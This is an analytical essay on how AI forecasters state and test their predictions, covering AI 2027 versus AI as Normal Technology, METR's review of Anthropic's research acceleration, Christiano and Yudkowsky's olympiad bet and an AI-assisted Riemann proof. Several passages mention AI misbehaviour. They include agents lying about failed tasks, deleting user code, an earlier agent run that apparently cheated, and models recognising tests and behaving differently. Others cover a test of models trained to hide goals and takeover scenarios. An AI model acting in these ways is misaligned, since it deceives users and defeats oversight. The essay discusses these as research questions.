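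Carlsmith describes another way to hold optimists to account. If p is a person's probability of doom now and q is what it will be later, a consistent person expects q to equal p on average. It follows that

P(q ≥ kp) ≤ 1/k

Someone who gives doom a 1% chance should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 10%. If they think there is a one in four chance that an alarming incident will raise it to 10%, their estimate should already be at least 2.5%. By the same rule, a pessimist who is 95% sure of doom, and so gives survival a 5% chance, should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that 5% to 50%.

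### What pessimists say would change their minds

Barak asked whether any evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations. A commenter sympathetic to the book said either of two developments would substantially change their own. The first was models almost never failing a safety test on tasks within their ability, which means almost never refusing wrongly, deleting a user's code, lying in their written reasoning or encouraging psychosis. The second was people completely understanding how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards, works. The commenter's overall view would probably stay the same in either case, because they saw many other problems.

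People who worry about AI disagree even about the first of these conditions. Another commenter warned that observed misbehaviour will fall to zero by default as models get better at recognising tests, and that this will look like progress. On that view, a low failure rate is reassuring only if models can't recognise the tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less specific. They acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as with some space probes, when they have "robust tools, strong predictive theories" and a solid understanding of their work. This implies that a good enough theory of how AI minds work would reassure them, but they don't say what it would have to predict, or how accurately. Soares's earlier suggestions, a rapid rise in humanity's competence and the experiment he proposed to Barnett, are no easier to use as tests.

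One possible test would address several of these worries. An independent team could secretly train some models to hide a goal, mix them with ordinary models and ask the developers to identify which ones have a hidden goal. Yudkowsky and Soares could say in advance how much their estimated probability of doom would fall if the developers found every one, and Barnett and colleagues could say how many misses would weaken their confidence in iteration. Both sides could learn something from the test before any AI is capable of killing anyone. However, the team would have to repeat it as models improved, and a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

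## "AI 2027" against "AI as Normal Technology"

Two other groups who disagree about takeoff did meet to look for a test. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. That month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its effects to spread gradually.

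The hard core of AI 2027 is the claim that AI able to do AI research will speed up that research so much that superintelligence soon follows. The belt consists of the assumptions the forecasters use to attach dates to this claim, such as how much AI speeds up research today and how quickly computing power grows. The forecasters can move a date by several years without giving up the core.

Narayanan and Kapoor's hard core is that a technology changes the world only as fast as people can put it to use. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, and developers need feedback from real use to make AI reliable. Their belt includes the assumption that benchmark scores overstate how useful a system is, so high scores alone don't threaten the core. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan explained that their argument about jobs depends on this slow spread but their argument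 about misuse does not, since an attacker needn't wait for organisations to adopt anything. On misuse, they argue that society can build up its defences. A serious AI-assisted attack would count against that argument but not against the economic one.

### Two days without a crux

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini met at a workshop held by CSET, a research centre in Washington. They spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two teams agreed on, which they revised together and published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

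Much of the agreement depends on a definition. By strong AGI, the two teams meant AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. (The AI 2027 team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as it got close.)

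The failed search for disagreements makes the dispute hard to settle soon, because events that both sides expect equally can't favour either. But the two teams did disagree about the extent or timing of some changes. Both expected AI's benchmark scores to rise faster than its usefulness, but they disagreed about how much faster. Both also expected AI agents to make occasional absurd mistakes, such as failing to book a flight and then lying about it. The AI 2027 team thought developers would plausibly fix these flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that for at least fifty years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. Many possible outcomes would refute this prediction, but its deadline is in the 2070s.

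In a comment under the article, a reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The same reader asked whether AI would still be normal technology if it did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research but people still supplied the new ideas. The article contains no answer to either question, and the second has since become pressing.

### "Developed and deployed"

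Narayanan and Kapoor did accept one refutation condition. They agreed that if strong AGI is "developed and deployed in the next decade", the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This is a real concession, with a deadline of about 2035. The phrase "no longer useful" softens it a little, since a framework can stop being useful without having been wrong.

It is also an all-of condition with two items. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company develops strong AGI by 2035 and, if one does, a 60% chance that it puts the system to general use by then. The chance of meeting the condition is 18%. There is a 12% chance that a company develops strong AGI but keeps it in the laboratory, perhaps because a government has forbidden its release, in which case the condition is not met.

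Yet such a case would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody will develop strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by training ever larger language models. They think building it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. Their refutation condition doesn't mention strong AGI built in a laboratory, but they could have said that it would prove them wrong too.

Perhaps they don't do so because they regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. This is sensible up to a point. Testing an AI on a copy of a hospital can't establish that it can run a real one, because real patients, staff and suppliers do things the copy's designers did not think of. But if a system counts as strong AGI only once it has worked in the world, "nobody will develop strong AGI in the lab" becomes true by definition and is no longer a prediction about what companies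 can build.

The two teams signed the same sentence but could read it as setting different conditions, because the joint-property view also changes what the word "deployed" adds. For the AI 2027 team, a system could be strong AGI before anyone outside the company had used it, so deployment is a separate requirement. For Narayanan and Kapoor, a system must already have been working in the world to become strong AGI, so "deployed" adds almost nothing and nearly all the difficulty lies in "developed".

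The meaning of "deployed" is least clear where the two forecasts differ most. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company first uses its best AI internally, to do research on the next one. Both teams agreed that a secret intelligence explosion of this kind would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. But it is unclear whether the company would have "deployed" its AI, because the system would be doing valuable work outside the economy that Narayanan and Kapoor mainly write about. They could settle this by saying whether a year of internal use would count as deployment.

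Narayanan and Kapoor have elsewhere made a concession that doesn't depend on deployment. They don't expect recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, to lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and using powerful AI. But in a passage that the joint article quotes, they conceded that they could be wrong about all of this, and that RSI would make it more likely that they were. They would treat RSI as evidence against their view, not as a refutation of it. That is reasonable, but they didn't say how strong the evidence would be or how anyone would know that RSI had been achieved.

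### The shared expectations a year later

Since the two teams agreed on so much, their joint expectations are a test of both. A year on, some are in trouble.

| Expectation in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could outscore experts on all the main benchmarks of 2025 by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still be unreliable at errands such as booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Too early to check, and no result would contradict it |
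| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding |
| Before strong AGI, AI won't work autonomously for long periods | Wrong for some kinds of task |
| Before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | Depends on whether a doubling is dramatic |
| In early 2029, AI won't be able to discover new science independently | Already wrong if mathematics counts |

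The expectation about errands is worded so cautiously that no outcome would refute it. The two teams said they would not be very surprised if AI still failed at errands in 2029, but someone who thought AI would probably succeed could say the same.

The expectation about autonomy fared badly within six months. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had written an operating system from a single prompt. They criticised the claim in detail, but also wrote that it added to mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help, without getting stuck or confused. They reported this evidence openly and gave it proper weight, but they didn't connect it to their own expectation, which it counted against, or say whether it had changed their confidence in anything else.

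The two teams expected that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". Since they wrote this, AI agents have settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November 2026, more than two years before that date. Defending the sentence by saying that mathematics isn't science would be monster-barring, unless the person also said which discoveries would count. More plausibly, "independently" was meant to include choosing the question. If so, the two teams could add that requirement and accept as a refutation an AI that picks a problem in chemistry, designs the experiments and gets a result that other laboratories can repeat.

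When an expectation that both sides shared turns out to be wrong, the failure can still favour the side that held it less firmly. If one team had given AI a 30% chance of discovering new science by 2029 and the other 10%, such a discovery would favour the first team by 3 to 1. The AI 2027 team said it agreed "only barely" that so little would change by early 2029, because it considered its own much faster scenario plausible. The failure therefore probably counts less against that team, but neither team published the probabilities needed to calculate how much less.

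### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

The AI 2027 team has been more willing than most forecasters to assess its own forecasts. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By the time of the joint article, they had changed these to 2030, 2035 and 2033 because of events since the scenario's publication and a better model.

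None of the three medians was 2027, either when the scenario came out or when the joint article did. The title is consistent with those medians, because a forecast with a long tail of late dates can have a most likely year well before its median. But most people mainly remember a title, and someone who knew only this one would have thought the forecasters more confident about 2027 than they were. When the forecasters answer critics by citing their medians, they should expect some people to suspect a motte-and-bailey, even though they published the medians from the start.

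In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). They found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantitative measures, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

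The results behind the 65% vary widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation hit $500 billion roughly four months late.

Some of the grades depended on the graders' choices. If they had averaged all 15 predictions individually, instead of first grouping them by subject, the pace would have been 75%, or 84% using the median. They rejected this method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less informative than what AI could do. They chose the lower figure but also published the higher one.

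The choice of which forecast to test mattered more. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures how long a coding task AI can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, this length had grown at 1.04 times the pace implied by the team's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the team had published, which contained an error. AI Futures Project is right to give both figures, since readers in 2025 could reasonably have relied on either the model or the graph.

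"AI 2027" also predicted that chatbots in ordinary use would cause no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Grok's "MechaHitler" outburst looks like a counterexample, but a footnote in the original excluded incidents that users deliberately provoke. Grok's behaviour was partly provoked, so the graders left the case open. The footnote resembles the qualifications that Flew complained about, except that the forecasters wrote it before the event.

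### The baseline behind the 17%

The speed-up that AI gives to the software side of AI research had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace, by far the lowest grade. This quantity matters most to the AI 2027 view, because the argument for a fast takeoff depends on it.

One of the graders later explained the figure in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. It was so low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the speed-up's size, not of how fast it was growing. The calculation compared a new estimate for early 2026 with the unrevised estimate for April 2025. (The grader described the pace as 17% slower than predicted, but must have meant 17% of the predicted pace, since 17% slower would be a good grade.)

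For example, to use invented numbers, suppose forecasters believe that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast at the start of a year, and predict 1.5 times by the end. They later learn that the true figure at the start was 1.0, and they estimate 1.25 at the end. Measured from the true start, the speed-up has grown by 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.3, which is 83% of the predicted pace. Measured from the mistaken start, it has grown by only 0.05, or 17%. The 83% measures how well they predicted the rate of change, while the 17% measures how far the world is behind their schedule.

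The team had a good reason to revise the starting figure. After the scenario came out, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI. This was outside evidence that early AI tools helped less than people thought, and accepting it made the team's own grade worse, whereas a definitional retreat would have improved it.

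A later update from the team is harder to judge. During 2026 the forecasters raised their overall estimate of the pace to roughly 70–90%, but they disclosed that they had also dropped some older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which they had predicted badly. They also announced that their dates would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. That is a legitimate thing to forecast, and some of the team had already been assuming it. But they could now blame a slowdown if the dates pass, so they ought to say in advance what would count as one.

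### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By then the best evidence about the speed-up was inside the AI companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

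The public part of the evidence is a version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

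The baseline matters here too, because if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR's subjective guess was that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more of them.

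Several numbers now circulate as "the speed-up", and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 12 times | How much faster Anthropic staff, in informal polls, said the best internal model made them at their own work |
| 2 times | The median speed-up in coding that Anthropic's technical staff reported in an earlier survey |
| 1.9 times | How fast Anthropic's benchmark index has risen since October 2025, compared with before |
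| 1.9 times | How much faster AI makes AI software research at the end of 2026 in the AI 2027 scenario |
| 1.4 times | The rise in the index when METR includes other developers' models |

The gap between 12 and 2 is plausible because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times faster. Experiments also still have to wait for computers, and many fail.

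METR's 1.9 can't be compared directly with the scenario's 1.9, because METR measured how fast models improve from all causes, while the scenario's figure is for software research alone. Suppose half of normal progress comes from software research and half from growing computing power, which hasn't accelerated. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised total progress to 1.8 times its old pace, so software research must be going 2.6 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8). If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.6. The scenario's 1.9 lies between these two results, so the forecast has done well, but nobody can yet say whether the world is behind the scenario or ahead of it, as Mowshowitz (2026) says it is, by several months, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

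That is still a striking recovery for a quantity that the forecasters graded at 17% in February. It also surprised people who take fast takeoff seriously. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of automated AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The evidence somewhat weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They had agreed that before strong AGI, automating one part of AI research would leave the rest as a bottleneck, so progress would not speed up dramatically. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If a doubling of the pace counts as dramatic, their expectation has failed. The AI 2027 team signed the same statement, but had already published a scenario in which the pace nearly doubled.

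The core of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is in less danger, because METR's finding concerns tasks that a computer can score, and they had said a year earlier that AI's performance on such tasks would improve faster than its usefulness. METR also says that the link between its figures and wider abilities is uncertain, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. By that standard, nobody has achieved RSI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about it does not yet apply. They could say now what would make it apply. A sustained fourfold acceleration might be enough, or a new model that AI had designed and trained without human researchers.

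### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic's safety policy draws such a line with its threshold for automated research, which Zinner (2026) sets out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" two years of ordinary progress in one, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

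In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that the report's private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was true of that indicator, but gave readers almost no idea how close it was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

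On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the report is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

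"Observe or expect" is met when either part is true, whereas "developed and deployed" requires both. The looser condition is better for a safety rule, because a rule that waits for proof would come into force too late. By the time a benchmark trend shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is months old, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had once recognised an acceleration only afterwards. This condition also makes a false alarm more likely. Because an expectation alone can meet it, Anthropic's announcement does not prove that AI 2027 is coming true, though some people cite it as proof.

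The announcement is also hard to refute. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. If progress at Anthropic slowed in 2027, the company could say it had expected later models to bring the doubling. It could rule out that defense by publishing a predicted range for its benchmark index at the end of 2027 and saying which values would show that it had declared the threshold met too early.

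### Who gets to judge

Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold. METR chose its own methods and conclusions and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it has no power over the decision, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The removed evidence includes forecasts for future models, which a threshold met by expectation depends on.

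METR has shown some independence. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion. In November it revealed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and that a member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

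Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. This is a fair reason for secrecy, since many people who worry about takeoff want to avoid a faster race. It also means that the crux between the two forecasts now depends on evidence that neither team can inspect. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress would then at least see the evidence without the company's redactions, though it may not know how to interpret it.

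### CRUX and open-world evaluations

The two teams ended their joint article by promising to keep working on measures that would distinguish their two futures early. Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped develop one approach, called open-world evaluation, in a paper for CRUX, a project on testing AI agents. An agent attempts one long task in the real world instead of answering thousands of short questions, and the people running the test describe what it did. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary benchmarks are practically impossible for such tasks, partly because of the cost.

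Google said that its agents built an operating system from one prompt, for $916.92 in computing fees. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that the agents in an earlier run had apparently cheated, and that Google had not defined what would count as human help. Google also did not publish the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. To be useful as evidence, such a test needs a definition of human help written in advance, an account of the failed attempts, and logs that other people can read.

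A single run is weak evidence of reliability, however well documented. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten is only three times as likely to pass one test as an agent that succeeds three times in ten. To be about 95% sure that an agent fails less than once in a hundred attempts, testers need roughly 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At Google's price, those runs would cost about $275,000 in computing fees. That is affordable for a question this important, although reading the logs would take far more work.

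Open-world tests could also measure the gap that the two teams disagreed about. Testers could give the same agents the same errands twice, once on a copy of a website built for testing and once on the live internet, with real payments and pages that change without notice. If the agents completed 98% of the errands on the copy and 95% on the live sites, the AI 2027 team would be right that the gap is modest, whereas 60% on the live sites would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Testers could do the same for AI research by comparing agents' scores on research benchmarks with how often a laboratory adopts the changes the agents propose. Repeating both comparisons every year would show whether the gap was closing at the five-to-ten-year pace that the AI 2027 team expects.

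## Two mathematical results named in advance as signs

People who argue about takeoff have also picked single achievements in advance as signs of what is coming. Two of these, both in mathematics, have now happened: a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two forecasters published probabilities before the gold medal. Several people warned what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mean before there was one, but without giving numbers.

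### Eight percent against sixteen

In November 2021 Yudkowsky debated takeoff with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected it to be more gradual. They wanted a disagreement that would be resolved soon, and found one in whether AI would win gold by 2025 at the olympiad, a two-day contest in which gifted school students work on six problems. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky said his own estimate was at least 16%. Christiano started at 4%, then went through ten years of past papers, noticed how often solving four of the six problems would have been enough for gold, and raised his estimate to 8%. He said he still deserved to lose some points for his first estimate.

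Under the terms set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), an AI built before the contest had to earn gold within the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky took these terms from a public challenge that also required developers to make the AI open-source. They ignored that rule because Yudkowsky complained that it could make a correct prediction count as false, and Christiano didn't care about it. The gold-medal scores that OpenAI and Google announced in July 2025 would not have met the rule, since neither company had made its model open-source.

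They were less careful about the deadline. On the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano acknowledged that they had sometimes said "end of 2025" and sometimes meant the 2025 contest. A gold in July satisfied both versions. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Value as evidence |
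|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky (1 bit) |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano (about ⅛ of a bit) |

A bit here is one doubling of the odds, so someone who had trusted the two men equally could now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 at most. The gain is small because Yudkowsky hadn't expected the medal either. A forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten him by about 3 to 1, and one commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have said more than 16%. Christiano added that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking about contest problems, which is a poor substitute for comparing their theories of takeoff. He thought it would be reasonable for an observer to hardly react.

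Christiano had also said beforehand how a gold medal would change his views. He might raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. To be consistent, he should have been ready to lower the first figure to about 28% if no medal came, since 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 28% is about 30%. He said he would change his views less if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. That is roughly what happened in 2025, when both companies' systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, which was the hardest by a rule he had written down in 2022.

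One bet is weak evidence. If Yudkowsky had won ten independent bets like the one on the olympiad, the evidence would have come to about 1,000 to 1, but the two men failed to find other bets. They looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could be badly wrong too, but found none that would be settled "before the end of days". Yudkowsky had listed events he thought fit Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could collect only once the end was already close.

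### Who called the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. As Aaronson (2026) explains it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that there are about as many primes up to any number n as there would be if each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error never much more than √n. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

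About a week earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of such a proof: does the formal statement match the original, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it rely on a bug in Lean? According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the Lean community's checks covered all four, and the proof passed them within a day. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that the checks also ruled out a changed definition, a worry with earlier proofs of this kind. Mathematicians therefore had a standard for accepting the proof before they saw it, but nobody had written down a comparable standard for what it would mean.

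Yudkowsky soon wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in full in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The record supports part of this. The oldest use of the Riemann hypothesis is a story in which people ask an AI to prove it, and the AI exterminates humanity by turning all the matter in the solar system into computers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the idea may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and points to a longer discussion in Yudkowsky's 2001 *Creating Friendly AI*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story in *Superintelligence* in 2014, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But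 the story is a warning about careless goals, and any harmless-sounding problem hard enough to use up unlimited computing power would do. As a forecast, it also has events in the wrong order, because the AI destroys the world before it finishes the proof.

The clearest warnings about ability date from 2024. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said then that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". When the proof arrived, he compiled the code himself and called it a historic moment. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a post from late 2024 in which Yudkowsky named the hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. So Yudkowsky did not invent the warning sign after the event, but one named two years earlier is much less impressive than one people had watched for three decades.

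Misremembering can make a record of early warnings look longer than it is. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), Häggström, the mathematician who coined "vulgopopperianism", describes how he meant to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another early warning. When he looked it up, he found that Alexander had written about a different famous problem, P versus NP, and he told his readers about the mistake.

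### How much alarm the proof justifies

Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He also pointed out that when AI solved earlier famous problems, one could ask whether it was solving only those that happened to be easy for it. Choosing a problem in advance does reduce this doubt. In October OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once, and in so large a collection some are bound to look spectacular. But the advantage is smaller than he suggested, because if P versus NP had been solved first, people could have cited Alexander instead.

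He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need 90%. By this analogy, the AI that proved the hypothesis isn't itself deadly, but the process that produced it may lead to something that is. He placed the danger in "the unpredictably immediate future" and gave no date that could be checked.

The proof came as a shock. Days earlier, the central estimate for its date on Metaculus had been 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s, although Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers up to date. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem (one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each) by the end of the year, and Claude itself had given a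 0.05% chance for the next 40 days.

But a surprise supports the pessimists only if they were less surprised than everyone else. Häggström, who expects AI to be able to start a spiral of self-improvement within months, calls the proof a huge surprise to "most of us". He recounts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) that at a seminar in 2025 he bet on AI over a human to prove the hypothesis, but he had not said that it would happen soon. Unlike the two men who gave probabilities for the olympiad, the people who warned about Riemann gave none to compare.

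Some people replied that a problem solved sooner than expected may simply have been easier than expected, as Barnett had said of the MATH benchmark. Soares granted this, but answered that radically more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. Their reply is also harder to defend here than it was for MATH, because mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt warned that judging a problem's difficulty after seeing the proof leads to moving the goalposts.

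A proof written without AI may provide independent evidence of how difficult the hypothesis is. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a 940-page draft of such a proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo. Masullo says it is far from ready and has many problems. If he can repair it, a single person could have proved the hypothesis at about the same time, and the AI proof would be a weaker sign of superhuman ability.

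The warning could also have been more gradual. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function lie exactly on a line, and mathematicians had long known only that each is less than 1/2 away from it. As late as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. In October, AI proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 away, a result covered in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Aaronson says that this result already had most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory. Anyone who had defined the warning sign as a distance from the line would have been warned six weeks earlier.

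### Two quiet weeks

Mowshowitz titled one section of his post "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". If the danger comes from later systems, as in the uranium comparison, he is right about the first two weeks, because pessimists also expected to survive them. A longer quiet period should count against the pessimists, but how much depends on the risk they had in mind, and those who never give a figure can dismiss any number of safe years. If their view implies a 1% chance of disaster in each month after the proof, a safe year favours the optimists by only 1.1 to 1 (1 / 0.99¹²). At 10% a month, it favours them by 3.5 to 1.

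Snider draws the opposite lesson. He agrees that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but thinks people should not raise their probability of doom. He argues that AI became superhuman at research before it could act broadly in the world, and that Claude stayed trustworthy as its ability grew, so people can leave it working unsupervised for weeks. An AI like this might be able to do safety research before AI becomes too dangerous to use for that work.

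He is right that the proof is evidence about ability and that good conduct is separate evidence, but his evidence of good conduct is thin. He reasons that if Claude had broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution, it would have triggered security procedures, and no such incident made the news. Logs of the whole project would be much better evidence. One commenter asked how research differs from "broad real-world autonomy", which Snider had not defined. Another doubted that any robust method of alignment exists for an AI to find. Such a method would also be harder to check than the proof, which Lean could confirm in a day, because no program can yet confirm that an AI's goals are safe.

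### What the sceptics said

Gary Marcus came closest to calling this result out of reach. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus was criticising someone else's ambition and did not say what would prove him wrong.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it means less than people think. Alpöge had guided Claude for months. The work relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and fields such as medicine have nothing like either. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little else. He didn't mention his rebuke, but he cited another of his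 2024 posts, in which he predicted that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

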